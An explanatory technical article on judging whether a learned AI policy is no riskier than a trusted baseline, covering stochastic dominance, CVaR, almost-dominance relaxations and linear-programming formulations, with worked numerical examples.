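# Bounding the downside risk of learned AI policies relative to a trusted baseline

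## What does it mean to bound a learned policy's risk by a trusted baseline?

A policy is a rule, possibly a random one, that maps what a system observes to what it does. For example, a chatbot's policy maps a prompt to a reply, and a driving program's policy maps sensor readings to steering and braking. A learned policy is produced by training, from data or by trial and error, so nobody wrote down in advance what it does in every situation. One way to limit the danger is to compare it with a trusted baseline, a policy whose risk people already accept, and to approve the learned policy only if it does no worse.

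A learned policy could be considered no worse than the baseline if it is no worse on average. A stochastic dominance constraint is stricter and requires the policy to be no worse across the whole distribution of outcomes. Under first-order dominance, the learned policy must be no more likely than the baseline to exceed any given level of harm. Second-order dominance is weaker and requires only that the expected amount by which harm exceeds each level be no greater than under the baseline.

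### Scenarios, costs and tails

To compare two policies, a tester runs each on a set of scenarios. A scenario is one sampled case, such as a prompt, a drive or a path of market prices. The tester assigns each run a loss, a number that is higher for worse outcomes.

Papers differ widely in how they get the number for harm, called the cost. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks for research on safe reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on a reward signal, with limits on harm). In its running tasks, the simulator adds one to the cost for every time step at which the robot breaks a speed limit, over at most 1,000 steps. Researchers can't count the harm in a chatbot's reply so directly, so *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses a cost model, a second network trained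 on preference judgements to score how harmful a reply is. If that network rates a catastrophe as only slightly worse than a rude answer, later calculations can't correct the error.

The same policy can incur different costs on different runs, because starting situations vary, the environment is partly random, and the policy may be random too. The possible costs and their probabilities make up the policy's cost distribution. Its 95% quantile is the cost that 95% of runs do not exceed. In symbols, for a random cost $C$ and a level $u$ between 0 and 1, the quantile is

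$$q_u = \inf\{x : P(C \le x) \ge u\}.$$

The tail is the rare, high-cost end of the distribution. A common summary of it is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean cost of the worst given fraction $\beta$ of outcomes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(C) = \frac{1}{\beta}\int_{1-\beta}^{1} q_u \, du.$$

With 100 recorded runs and $\beta = 0.1$, the estimate is the average of the ten largest costs. Authors label this quantity differently. Tetteh and Fleming write 0.1 for the worst 10%, while Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, use the confidence level, which would be 0.9 here.

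### Why a limit on average cost is not enough

Most work on safe reinforcement learning tries to maximize a policy's reward while keeping its expected cost within a budget. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) gives a simple example of how this can allow very bad outcomes. If a policy has zero cost in 95% of runs and a large cost $L$ in the rest, its expected cost is $0.05L$, so a budget of 25 allows $L$ to be as high as 500. The limit rises as the bad outcome becomes rarer. If it happens in one run out of 10,000, the same budget allows a cost of 250,000.

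The budget constrains the tail a little. When costs are never negative, the mean of the worst 10% of runs cannot exceed ten times the overall mean, so a budget of 25 caps it at 250. For the worst 0.1% of runs the cap is 25,000, which offers little protection.

Training usually doesn't correct for this. A standard technique penalizes cost and increases the penalty weight while the average cost exceeds the budget. Tetteh and Fleming point out that the weight depends only on how far the average exceeds the budget, so two policies with the same mean cost get the same correction even if their costs are distributed differently. In their example, a policy has zero cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, which is within a budget of 25, but its CVaR for the worst 10% of episodes is 100.

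They also looked for the problem in trained policies. They ran the final policies from five standard algorithms for 100 episodes each on simulated navigation tasks, then compared the mean cost over all episodes and over the worst tenth with a budget of 25. The clearest example came from constrained policy optimisation (CPO) on a task where a robot must reach goals while avoiding hazards. Its mean cost was 19, within the budget, but the mean over the worst tenth was 139. These figures are averages over only three training runs, and the robot barely did the task, earning a return of 2.9 where the best methods earned about 25. The other results are weaker evidence that a policy can meet the budget on average and still far exceed it in its worst episodes. Those policies had worst-tenth means of 110 to 455, but their overall mean costs of 47 to 87 were already over budget.

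Language-model training has the same gap. Safe RLHF, a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to be helpful while capping its average harmfulness score. Chittepu and colleagues object that capping the average doesn't guarantee against rare but severely harmful replies, such as toxic text or leaked private data.

One could go to the other extreme and forbid harm outright. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) requires a policy to stay within a fixed damage budget with probability one, in every run. Its method calculates the budget a safe policy needs from the worst next state that has any positive probability, however small. This suits a system with a modest number of known states. But a language model that samples its words gives almost every possible reply some probability, including harmful ones. Unless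 a filter removes the harmful replies, a probability-one limit would rule out ordinary language models, and probably the baseline too.

A cap on CVaR falls between the two. Tetteh and Fleming use one, counting a policy as tail-safe if the worst tenth of its outcomes averages no more than 25, but someone still has to choose that threshold.

### Why compare with a baseline

Some industries have agreed on numerical risk limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites US aviation, where failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Developers of the most capable AI systems mostly use capability thresholds instead,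 which are levels of skill that trigger extra safeguards and serve as a proxy for risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every provider below 25% on defining its risk tolerance in terms that outsiders could verify.

Without an agreed level of acceptable risk, an existing practice can serve as the standard. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), a company that makes a significant change to a European railway can justify the risk by following a recognised code of practice, estimating the risk explicitly, or comparing the new system with a "reference system". The reference system must have proven acceptably safe in use, still qualify for approval today, and have similar functions and operating conditions. Where the new system deviates from it, the company must show "at least the same safety level" or find additional safety measures.

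The difference in risk relative to a baseline, called marginal risk, is also generally easier to measure than total risk, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. *MARIA* (2025) gives the practical reason that many organisations have run their existing process for years without recording which decisions were right, so they have no reliable error rate against which to judge a new AI system. Some measurement errors also cancel when two policies are compared. If a cost model scores every reply two points too high, a check against an absolute threshold is off by two points, but the difference between the two policies is unchanged.

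Bounding a learned policy's risk by a baseline's means accepting the baseline's level of risk. If the baseline causes a disaster once in a thousand runs, a learned policy that does the same satisfies the bound. Under railway law, the risks covered by a qualifying reference system explicitly count as acceptable for the new system. A comparison per run also leaves out the number of runs. A chatbot with the same distribution of harm per run as the baseline but ten times the traffic will cause ten times as many catastrophes on average.

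The baseline may also move. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the riskiest models already on the market, and found that developers were inconsistent about which they meant. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk climbs while each new release looks like a small step. Competitors make this worse because, according to GovAI, some companies' safety frameworks allow them to lower their safeguards if a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that this could lead each company to behave recklessly, partly because it expects the others to.

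A strict no-worse rule prevents this drift if each model really is no worse than its predecessor, because the latest is then no worse than the first. The drift comes from tolerating small increases in risk, from measurement errors, or from switching to a riskier baseline.

### What makes a baseline trusted

Railways trust a baseline because they have long experience with it. A system that has been in service for years has had many chances to fail, so its record contains at least some information about rare accidents.

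For self-driving cars, the trusted baseline is human performance. The *Statement of safety principles* (2024), a section of the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, calls for safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers". People disagree about which human driver should set the standard. The UK Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper, lists three options that the Law Commissions had offered: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver, whom the vehicle would have to beat overall. Respondents agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but were divided beyond that. In a later consultation, 56% of respondents supported the careful-and-competent standard and 39% opposed it.

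The choice of baseline matters most in the tail of the cost distribution. The Department for Transport notes that the average driver includes people who are distracted or drunk. Their crashes count towards the baseline's risk, so a learned policy judged against the average driver is allowed more risk. The department proposes the careful and competent driver instead, partly because a draft UN regulation uses the same standard and partly because nobody has defined a higher one.

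AI developers often use their own previous model as the trusted baseline. How much trust it deserves depends on how long people have used it, what they have used it for, and whether anyone recorded its failures.

In language-model training, the baseline may be an earlier stage of the same model. Developers usually train a model to imitate example replies, a step called supervised fine-tuning, before applying reinforcement learning. Chittepu and colleagues use the supervised model as their reference policy and judge the final model's costs against it. This is convenient because a developer can run the supervised model on any prompt as often as they like, which is hardly possible with a careful human driver. But the supervised model is the reference because reinforcement learning starts from it, and it may never have served users. Calling it trusted requires a separate argument about the tail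 of its own cost distribution.

### Two policies

Suppose a company has a trusted baseline and a learned policy that might replace it. A run can go well (a loss of 0), end in an ordinary failure (a loss of 10) or end in a catastrophe (a loss of 100). These numbers are invented, and we assume for now that the company knows them exactly.

| | Baseline | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost 0 | 90% of runs | 97% of runs |
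| Cost 10 | 9.9% of runs | 2.8% of runs |
| Cost 100 | 0.1% of runs | 0.2% of runs |
| Mean cost | 1.09 | 0.48 |
| 95% quantile | 10 | 0 |
| 99.9% quantile | 10 | 100 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 19 | 28 |

The learned policy's mean cost is less than half the baseline's, but it has twice as many catastrophes. A budget of 1 on expected cost would allow the learned policy and rule out the trusted baseline.

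Which policy does better in the tail depends on how much of the tail one counts. Over the worst 5% of runs, the learned policy still does better than the baseline, because its ordinary failures are so much rarer that a good part of its worst 5% consists of runs where nothing went wrong. Over the worst 1%, it does clearly worse. The two policies are equal at about the worst 3.9%, so a company that reports CVaR for the worst 5% or 10%, both common choices, would see an improvement.

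In a million runs, the learned policy has 71,000 fewer ordinary failures and 1,000 more catastrophes than the baseline. Whether this lowers the mean cost depends on the figure of 100. If a catastrophe is more than 71 times as bad as an ordinary failure, the baseline has the lower mean cost. People who agree on every probability in the table could easily disagree about that ratio.

The same increase in harm sounds more alarming as "twice as many catastrophes" than as "one more per thousand runs". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating increases in absolute terms, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. On that advice, the company should consider the extra 1,000 catastrophes per million runs and how many runs it expects. In practice it would not know the probabilities, and a test with too few scenarios might show no catastrophe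 from either policy.

Should the company accept the learned policy?

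## What does it take for one distribution of outcomes to dominate another?

Whether the company should accept the learned policy depends on what "no worse" means. The learned policy has a lower mean cost but a higher rate of catastrophes, so it passes a rule that compares means and fails one that compares catastrophe rates. It also fails both first-order and second-order dominance constraints.

In what follows, $C_\pi$ is the random cost of a run under the learned policy and $C_0$ the random cost under the baseline.

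### First-order dominance

Under first-order dominance, the learned policy must be no more likely than the baseline to exceed any cost level:

$$P(C_\pi > x) \le P(C_0 > x) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

Dentcheva, Henrion and Ruszczyński, in *Stability and Sensitivity of Optimization Problems with First Order Stochastic Dominance Constraints*, describe first-order dominance as a continuum of probability constraints, one for each outcome level. The running example has only three possible costs, so two comparisons are enough. The learned policy does better on the first, costing more than 0 in 3% of runs, against 10% for the baseline. But it reaches a cost of 100 in 0.2% of runs, against 0.1% for the baseline, so first-order dominance fails.

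An equivalent condition is that the learned policy's quantile is no higher than the baseline's at every $u$ between 0 and 1. To see why, suppose each policy is run 1,000 times, with outcomes at exactly the stated rates, and each set of runs is sorted from lowest cost to highest. If the learned policy were never more likely than the baseline to exceed any cost level, it would not cost more at any position. It does better at 70 positions, from the 901st to the 970th, where it costs 0 and the baseline costs 10, and it ties at 929. But it does worse at the 999th, where it has one of its two catastrophes and the baseline has an ordinary failure, so the condition fails.

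Two runs at the same position need not come from the same scenario. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2020), a philosophical defence of dominance as a general theory of rational choice, illustrates this with two tickets on a single coin toss. One pays \$1 on heads and the other pays \$2 on tails. The tails ticket does worse if the coin lands heads, but it still dominates because it gives the same chance of winning at least \$1 and a better chance of winning \$2.

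In the same way, a learned policy can dominate the baseline while doing worse on particular prompts or for some users, provided it does better on enough others. Tarsney would reply that the value assigned to an outcome should already include everything that matters about it. So a company that cares about who is harmed has to include that in the values it assigns to outcomes, or compare the policies separately for each group.

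The learned policy first-order dominates the baseline exactly when every decision-maker who dislikes cost finds it at least as good as the baseline. Let $v(c)$ be how bad a decision-maker considers a cost of $c$. If they dislike cost, $v$ never falls as $c$ rises, and in the standard theory they prefer the policy with the lower expected value of $v$.

This is because any non-decreasing $v$ is a stack of upward steps at different cost levels, so its expected value is the sum of each step's height times the probability of exceeding that step's level. If the learned policy has the lower probability at every level, its sum can't be higher. The converse also holds. If every decision-maker accepts the learned policy, then so does one who cares only about whether the cost exceeds 50, which means the policy is no more likely than the baseline to exceed 50. The same is true of every other level.

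The first-order test depends only on how outcomes are ranked, so its result would be the same if a cost model scored a catastrophe at 20 or 2,000 instead of 100.

### Second-order dominance

Second-order dominance compares expected excess costs:

$$E[(C_\pi - \eta)_+] \le E[(C_0 - \eta)_+] \quad \text{for every } \eta,$$

where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. A run that costs 100 has an excess of 90 over the level $\eta = 10$, and a run that costs 10 has none. The expected excess is also the area under the curve of exceedance probabilities to the right of $\eta$:

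$$E[(C - \eta)_+] = \int_\eta^\infty P(C > x)\, dx.$$

If one curve is never above the other, the area under it is never larger, so a policy that passes the first-order test also passes the second-order test.

Some policies pass only the second test. Suppose a cautious policy has no catastrophes but fails in ordinary ways in 10.5% of runs. It goes wrong more often than the baseline, so first-order dominance fails. Its expected excess above a level of 0 is 1.05, against 1.09 for the baseline, and its expected excess above a level of 10 is zero, against 0.09. For both policies, expected excess changes linearly between those levels, so the cautious policy is no worse at any level and passes the second test. Per million runs, it has 6,000 more ordinary failures than the baseline and 1,000 fewer catastrophes.

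The learned policy makes the opposite trade, accepting more catastrophes for fewer ordinary failures, which second-order dominance never allows. Ordinary failures cost 10, so they add nothing to the expected excess above 10, and having fewer of them can't offset the extra catastrophes. For levels $\eta$ between 0 and 10, the expected excess is $1.09 - 0.1\eta$ for the baseline and $0.48 - 0.03\eta$ for the learned policy. The learned policy is worse from about 8.7, where the lines cross, up to 100, and from 10 onwards its expected excess is exactly double the baseline's.

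Second-order dominance holds exactly when every risk-averse decision-maker finds the learned policy at least as good as the baseline. A risk-averse person finds each additional unit of cost at least as bad as the one before, so their $v$ is convex as well as non-decreasing. Such a $v$ is a sum of "hinges", functions that stay at zero up to some level $\eta$ and then rise in a straight line. The expected value of each hinge is an expected excess, so if no expected excess is larger under the learned policy, the expected value of $v$ isn't larger either. Conversely, each hinge is itself the $v$ of a possible risk-averse person, so if all risk-averse people find the learned policy at least as good, no expected excess is larger. Dentcheva and Yi (2025), in *Relaxation of stochastic dominance constraints via optimal mass transport*, say that second-order dominance is the most popular version because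 of this link to risk aversion.

In the running example, a risk-neutral person compares mean costs and prefers the learned policy. Someone who squares the costs before averaging them gets 22.8 for the learned policy and 19.9 for the baseline, and prefers the baseline.

### CVaR and other weightings of the tail

Second-order dominance is also equivalent to a statement about CVaR, the mean cost of the worst fraction $\beta$ of runs. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *Exact penalization, level function method, and modified cutting-plane method for stochastic programs*, describe it as a continuum of CVaR constraints, one for each probability level. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński, in *Dual Stochastic Dominance and Related Mean-Risk Models*, obtained the quantile form of the order from the duality theory of convex functions. Two identities connect expected excess with CVaR:

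$$E[(C-\eta)_+] = \max_{0 \le \beta \le 1} \beta\,\big(\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(C) - \eta\big), \qquad \beta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(C) = \min_\eta \big(\beta\eta + E[(C-\eta)_+]\big).$$

In the first identity, we add up how far the worst fraction $\beta$ of runs lie above $\eta$, counting runs below $\eta$ as negative. This total is largest when the fraction includes every run above $\eta$ and none below, and it then equals the expected excess. So if one policy's CVaR is no worse than another's at every fraction, its expected excess is also no worse at every level $\eta$. The second identity gives the converse.

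A single CVaR limit checks only one of these fractions. If the company required the learned policy to match the baseline's CVaR, the policy would meet the limit for the worst 5% of runs but not for the worst 1%. A smaller fraction can also miss the difference, since over the worst 0.1% every run of either policy is a catastrophe and both have a CVaR of 100. The learned policy's CVaR is worse only for fractions between 0.1% and 3.9%, and a company that doesn't already know the catastrophe rates can't tell which fraction to check.

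Another option is to weight the whole distribution. A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of quantiles,

$$\rho_w(C) = \int_0^1 w(u)\, q_u\, du,$$

in which the weights $w(u)$ are non-negative, average to 1 and never decrease as $u$ rises, so worse outcomes count at least as much as better ones. Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, introduced these measures as a way to express an investor's aversion to risk. A constant weight gives the mean. A weight of 20 on the worst 5% and zero elsewhere gives CVaR for the worst 5%.

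A policy that passes second-order dominance is no worse than the baseline on any spectral risk measure, because the non-decreasing weighting that defines such a measure is a mixture of CVaR weightings. A single quantile is not a spectral risk measure, because all of its weight is at one point and outcomes beyond that point get none. First-order dominance guarantees that the policy is no worse on every single quantile as well.

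Chittepu and colleagues list several weightings that a developer could choose to suit the use, including a linear one, $w(u) = 2u$, and a power family, $w(u) = (1+\lambda)u^\lambda$. Linear weighting puts more emphasis on bad outcomes than the mean does, but in the running example it still favours the learned policy by 0.95 to 2.08. The power family favours the baseline only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 35, because catastrophes in this example are so rare that a milder emphasis on the tail gives them little weight.

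| Criterion | Baseline | Learned policy | Is the learned policy no worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a cost of 10 or more | 10% | 3% | Yes |
| Probability of a cost of 100 | 0.1% | 0.2% | No |
| Expected excess above 5 | 0.59 | 0.33 | Yes |
| Expected excess above 10 | 0.09 | 0.18 | No |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 11.8 | 9.6 | Yes |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 19 | 28 | No |
| Linear spectral risk measure | 2.08 | 0.95 | Yes |
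| Mean squared cost | 19.9 | 22.8 | No |

### Costs, profits and the sign

Most of the literature on stochastic dominance comes from economics and finance, where outcomes are profits and larger is better. The bad outcomes are then in the lower tail, and second-order dominance compares the expected shortfall below each level $\eta$, $E[(\eta - X)_+]$. For costs, Dentcheva and Yi use a separate name, the increasing convex order. A cost $A$ is smaller than a cost $B$ in this order exactly when $-A$ dominates $-B$ in the second-order sense.

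Unlike some papers on costs, Chittepu and colleagues keep the definition in which the dominating variable is the larger one. A policy whose costs dominate is therefore the more harmful one, and their training aims for the reference policy's costs to dominate the learned policy's.

For first-order dominance, the choice between costs and profits only affects naming. For second-order dominance, applying the profit formula to costs gives a different test. It measures how far costs fall below each level, so the result depends mostly on the good runs. In the running example, the learned policy's costs fall short of 10 by 9.7 on average, and the baseline's by 9.0. At a level of 100, the average shortfalls are 99.52 and 98.91. The learned policy scores better at every positive level, so an engineer who reused a finance library without flipping the sign would approve it even though it has twice as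 many catastrophes.

### Why few policies pass

The learned policy does not dominate the baseline, and the baseline does not dominate the learned policy either, because the baseline's mean cost is higher. Dominance is only a partial order, so it leaves many pairs of policies unranked, which Chittepu and colleagues describe as a practical drawback.

Tarsney calls the principle that one should never choose a dominated option almost entirely uncontroversial. But that principle allows the company to choose either policy here, because neither dominates the other. A dominance constraint is stricter, since it keeps the baseline unless the new policy dominates it, so it needs a separate justification. One might be that people have already accepted the baseline's risks and nobody has accepted the new ones. However, the learned policy would prevent 71,000 ordinary failures per million runs, and someone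 who expects to suffer one of them could reasonably object to keeping the baseline.

A very small difference in the tail can break dominance. Suppose a third policy failed only once in a billion runs, with a cost of 101. The baseline's cost never exceeds 100, so the third policy would fail both tests despite being better in almost every way. Light (2026), in *Tractable Relaxations of Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and CVaR*, objects that exact dominance is all-or-nothing. A single extreme decision-maker can rule it out, and a near miss counts the same as a large failure.

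Light compared two groups of sellers on Olist, an online marketplace, deliberately choosing groups for which dominance was likely. One group had a much better record of handing orders to carriers before 2018, and it later had the better average on every measure of delivery and customer reviews. It still did not first-order dominate the other group, because it did slightly worse in a small part of the distribution of one measure of transit time. Light also notes that noise in a finite sample can produce small reversals like this, so statistical tests of dominance have to allow for it.

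The baseline itself always satisfies the constraint, because any policy is no worse than itself. Lakshmanan, Pichler and Kopa (2025), in *Higher-Order Stochastic Dominance Constraints in Optimization*, warn that dominance is a tight requirement in practice and that it is often hard to find anything that satisfies it. The baseline may be almost the only policy that does. The learner can fall back on the baseline only if it can reproduce it, which a driving program may not be able to do when the baseline is a careful human. Dentcheva and Yi consider benchmarks that no available decision can dominate, and give radiation therapy design as an area where an ideal benchmark may be unattainable.

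A gradual rollout doesn't solve the problem. If the company used the learned policy for a random 1% of runs and the baseline for the rest, the catastrophe rate would be 0.101%, which is still above 0.1%. Any random mixture of the two fails for the same reason. The company would have to change the learned policy so that it causes catastrophes in at most 0.1% of runs, for example by finding the situations that lead to them and using the baseline in those situations. If the extra catastrophes became ordinary failures, the policy would pass both tests and keep nearly all of its advantage.

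### Almost stochastic dominance

The usual response to near misses is to tolerate small ones. The economists Leshno and Levy proposed this in 2002 under the name almost stochastic dominance. For the first-order version, draw both policies' curves of exceedance probabilities and measure the area between them. The violation ratio is the share of that area in which the learned policy is worse:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\int \big(P(C_\pi > x) - P(C_0 > x)\big)_+ dx}{\int \big|P(C_\pi > x) - P(C_0 > x)\big|\, dx}.$$

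The learned policy almost dominates the baseline if this ratio is within a preset tolerance below one half. A ratio of zero is exact dominance. A ratio below one half shows only that the learned policy has the lower mean, so a tolerance close to one half reduces the test to comparing means. A second-order version applies the same idea to expected excesses. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) uses both versions to compare language models, partly because exact dominance is hard to establish from a finite sample.

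In the running example, the learned policy's advantage is 7 percentage points over the cost levels from 0 to 10, an area of 0.7. Its disadvantage is 0.1 percentage points over the levels from 10 to 100, an area of 0.09. The violation ratio is $0.09/(0.7 + 0.09)$, or about 11%. A company that tolerates a ratio of up to 15% would accept the policy.

*Tests for almost stochastic dominance* (2024) describes the relaxation as a ranking that "most" decision-makers would agree with once some "extreme or pathological" preferences are excluded. The formula for the violation ratio implies that, at a tolerance of $\varepsilon$, the remaining decision-makers are those for whom a unit of cost is never more than $1/\varepsilon - 1$ times as bad in one part of the range as in another. Even if they give the most weight to the cost levels where the learned policy is worse and the least to those where it is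 better, its gains are at least as large as its losses. *Almost Dominance* (Song and Sun, 2025) relies on a result with the same factor, which Zheng proved in 2018 for comparisons of income inequality. The factor is about 7.8 at the learned policy's violation ratio, so these decision-makers can regard a catastrophe as at most 71 times as bad as an ordinary failure.

The comparison excludes anyone who thinks a catastrophe is more than 71 times as bad as an ordinary failure. It may be fair to treat such a person as extreme in an investment problem. But if the ordinary failure is a rude reply and the catastrophe is a death, most people would put the ratio far above 71, and a constraint on the tail is supposed to protect those people.

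The tolerance also allows more catastrophes as ordinary performance improves. With a tolerance of 5%, the area of violation can be up to one nineteenth of the area of improvement. If the learned policy still goes wrong in 3% of runs, it could pass with about 1,400 catastrophes per million runs, compared with the baseline's 1,000. A larger reduction in ordinary failures would allow even more catastrophes.

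Unlike exact first-order dominance, the violation ratio depends on the numerical costs. If the cost assigned to a catastrophe were 20 instead of 100, the ratio would fall from 11% to 1.4%, even if both policies behaved exactly as before. Squaring the gaps between quantiles before adding them gives large costs more influence. With a catastrophe at 100 again, this version gives a ratio of 54%, and the learned policy fails at any permitted tolerance. The choice of formula can therefore decide whether a policy passes, even if no one has discussed how many catastrophes are acceptable.

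Optimisation researchers sometimes relax the constraint by enforcing it only over a bounded interval of outcome levels, as Dentcheva, Henrion and Ruszczyński do. They do this because the two probabilities being compared become equal at the extremes, which leaves none of the slack that their theory needs. The choice of interval matters a great deal for safety. A second-order constraint on cost levels from 0 to 8 would accept the learned policy, because the crossing at 8.7 lies outside that interval.

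Light proposes two relaxations that give more control. The first limits the expected deterioration to a chosen fraction of the expected improvement. The smallest fraction at which the learned policy passes is $0.09/0.7$, or about 13%. This test has the same weakness as the violation ratio, since improvements in ordinary runs can still offset catastrophes. The second relaxation bounds how much weight each individual comparison can receive, and requires the new policy to do no worse under every weighting within those bounds. A company could allow the full weight to fall on any comparison at a catastrophic cost level, which makes the test exact there, and restrict the weights elsewhere so that small reversals among ordinary failures don't matter. The Olist sellers might pass such a test, but the learned policy would not, because it is worse than the baseline at the catastrophic levels.

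## How is a policy computed under a dominance constraint?

A company could train policies in the usual way, test each one for dominance and discard those that fail. Since few policies pass, it might end up discarding all of them. The alternative is to make dominance a condition of the optimisation itself. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński (2004), in *Optimization with stochastic dominance constraints*, introduced problems of this type. For costs, the second-order version is

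$$\max_z\ f(z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad E[(C(z)-\eta)_+] \le E[(C_0-\eta)_+] \ \text{ for every } \eta.$$

Here $z$ is the decision, $C(z)$ is its random cost, and $f(z)$ scores it on what the company wants, such as helpfulness, speed or a low mean cost. $C_0$ is again the baseline's cost, known in this literature as the benchmark. The solution is the decision with the highest $f(z)$ among those that meet the constraint.

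### From infinitely many conditions to a few

The constraint contains infinitely many conditions, one for every level $\eta$. But if the baseline's costs come from $n$ recorded scenarios, it is enough to check the conditions where $\eta$ equals one of those $n$ costs.

The constraint only needs to be checked at the baseline's own costs. The baseline's expected excess is piecewise linear in $\eta$, with bends only at those costs. The new policy's expected excess is convex, so between any two points its curve lies on or below the straight line joining them. If the policy is no worse at two neighbouring baseline costs, it is therefore no worse anywhere between them. At the highest baseline cost the baseline's excess is zero, so the policy passes the check there only if its cost never exceeds that value. Below the lowest baseline cost, lowering $\eta$ by one unit raises the baseline's expected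 excess by exactly one and the policy's by at most one, so no new violation can appear.

Suppose there are four equally likely scenarios, in which the baseline has costs of 0, 0, 10 and 40. The table shows the total excess across all four scenarios for the baseline and two candidate policies.

| Costs in the four scenarios | Excess above 0 | Excess above 10 | Excess above 40 | Second order | First order |
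|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: 0, 0, 10, 40 | 50 | 30 | 0 | | |
| Candidate A: 0, 0, 0, 45 | 45 | 35 | 5 | Fails | Fails |
| Candidate B: 5, 5, 5, 30 | 45 | 20 | 0 | Passes | Fails |

Both candidates have a mean cost of 11.25, which improves on the baseline's 12.5. Candidate A fails the dominance constraint because it lowers the cost by 10 in one scenario but raises it by 5 in the worst one. Candidate B passes because its worst cost is 10 lower than the baseline's, which more than offsets the small costs it adds where the baseline had none.

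First-order dominance also needs checking only at the baseline's costs. Between those costs, the baseline's probability of exceeding a level is constant, and the policy's probability never increases as the level rises. Candidate B fails the check because its cost exceeds 0 in all four scenarios, while the baseline's cost exceeds 0 in only two.

The same test can be done by ranking the outcomes. *Inverse stochastic dominance constraints and rank dependent expected utility theory* (Dentcheva and Ruszczyński, 2004) expresses second-order dominance as a relation between Lorenz curves, which are running totals of sorted outcomes. Starting from the worst scenario, the baseline's running totals are 40, 50, 50 and 50. Candidate B's are 30, 35, 40 and 45, which never exceed the baseline's, so it passes. Candidate A fails at the first scenario, with a total of 45. Each total is the corresponding CVaR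 from the previous section multiplied by the number of scenarios it covers. The rank version is numerically tractable when all scenarios are equally likely.

### Why second order is easier than first order

Suppose the decision is how to divide money among assets. In each scenario, the portfolio's loss is the sum of the amounts held times each asset's loss, so the cost $c_i(z)$ in scenario $i$ is linear in $z$. The excess above a level is not linear, because it bends at the level, but an extra variable can stand in for it. For each of the $N$ scenarios of the new policy and each baseline cost $b_j$, introduce a variable $s_{ij}$ and require

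$$s_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad s_{ij} \ge c_i(z) - b_j, \qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} s_{ij} \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} (b_k - b_j)_+ .$$

Setting $s_{ij}$ above the true excess only makes the last condition harder to meet, so the three conditions have a solution exactly when the portfolio satisfies the dominance constraint. The conditions are all linear. If $f$ is also linear, the problem is a linear programme, and standard solvers find its true optimum.

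First-order dominance has no such form, because a blend of two acceptable decisions can be unacceptable. Suppose one portfolio loses 0, 0, 10 and 40 in the four scenarios, and another loses 40, 10, 0 and 0. Each has exactly the baseline's distribution, so both pass both tests. Putting half the money in each gives losses of 20, 5, 5 and 20. This blend fails first-order dominance because it loses something in every scenario, but it passes second-order dominance, with total excesses of 50, 20 and 0. Any blend of decisions that pass the second-order test also passes, because the excess is a convex function of the cost. *Semi-Infinite Probabilistic Optimization* (2004) proves more generally that, under rather weak assumptions, the convexified version of the first-order relation is equivalent to second-order dominance.

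Enforcing first-order dominance exactly requires binary variables that record whether scenario $i$ exceeds $b_j$, and a limit on how many scenarios do. Solvers then have to search through combinations of values for these variables, which can take far longer than solving a linear programme of the same size.

A formulation by Luedtke, based on a theorem of Strassen, makes the difference between the first-order and second-order tests easier to see. With equal numbers of equally likely scenarios, a policy passes the first-order test if each of its costs can be paired with a different baseline cost that is at least as high. For the second-order test, each cost only has to be covered by a weighted average of baseline costs, as long as the weights on each baseline cost add up to one across all the policy's costs. Candidate B's cost of 30 is covered by three quarters of the baseline's 40 and a quarter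 of one of its zeros. The rest of the baseline averages 6.7, which is enough to cover each of the three costs of 5. The second-order problem is linear because the weights can be fractions, whereas the first-order pairings require integer variables.

Both kinds of programme become very large. *Learning to Optimize with Stochastic Dominance Constraints* (Dai, Xue and colleagues, 2023) points out that the number of extra variables in the standard forms grows with the square of the number of scenarios. A thousand scenarios for each policy give a million extra variables, and 100,000 give ten billion.

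### The multiplier as a utility function

A common way to handle a constraint is to replace it with a penalty in the objective for each unit by which a decision exceeds the limit. With the right penalty per unit, called the Lagrange multiplier, the constrained solution remains optimal when the constraint is removed. A dominance constraint can have a multiplier at every cost level, and together these multipliers form a utility function.

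For example, suppose the company uses the learned policy (mean cost 0.48) in a random fraction $w$ of runs and the cautious policy from the previous section (mean cost 1.05, with no catastrophes) in the rest. It wants the lowest mean cost that second-order dominance allows. The dominance constraint limits $w$ only at a cost level of 10, where the mixture's expected excess is $0.18w$ and the baseline's is 0.09. The best choice is therefore $w = 0.5$.

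This mixture has a mean cost of 0.765, compared with the baseline's 1.09, and the same catastrophe rate. It even passes the first-order test, although neither of its two components does.

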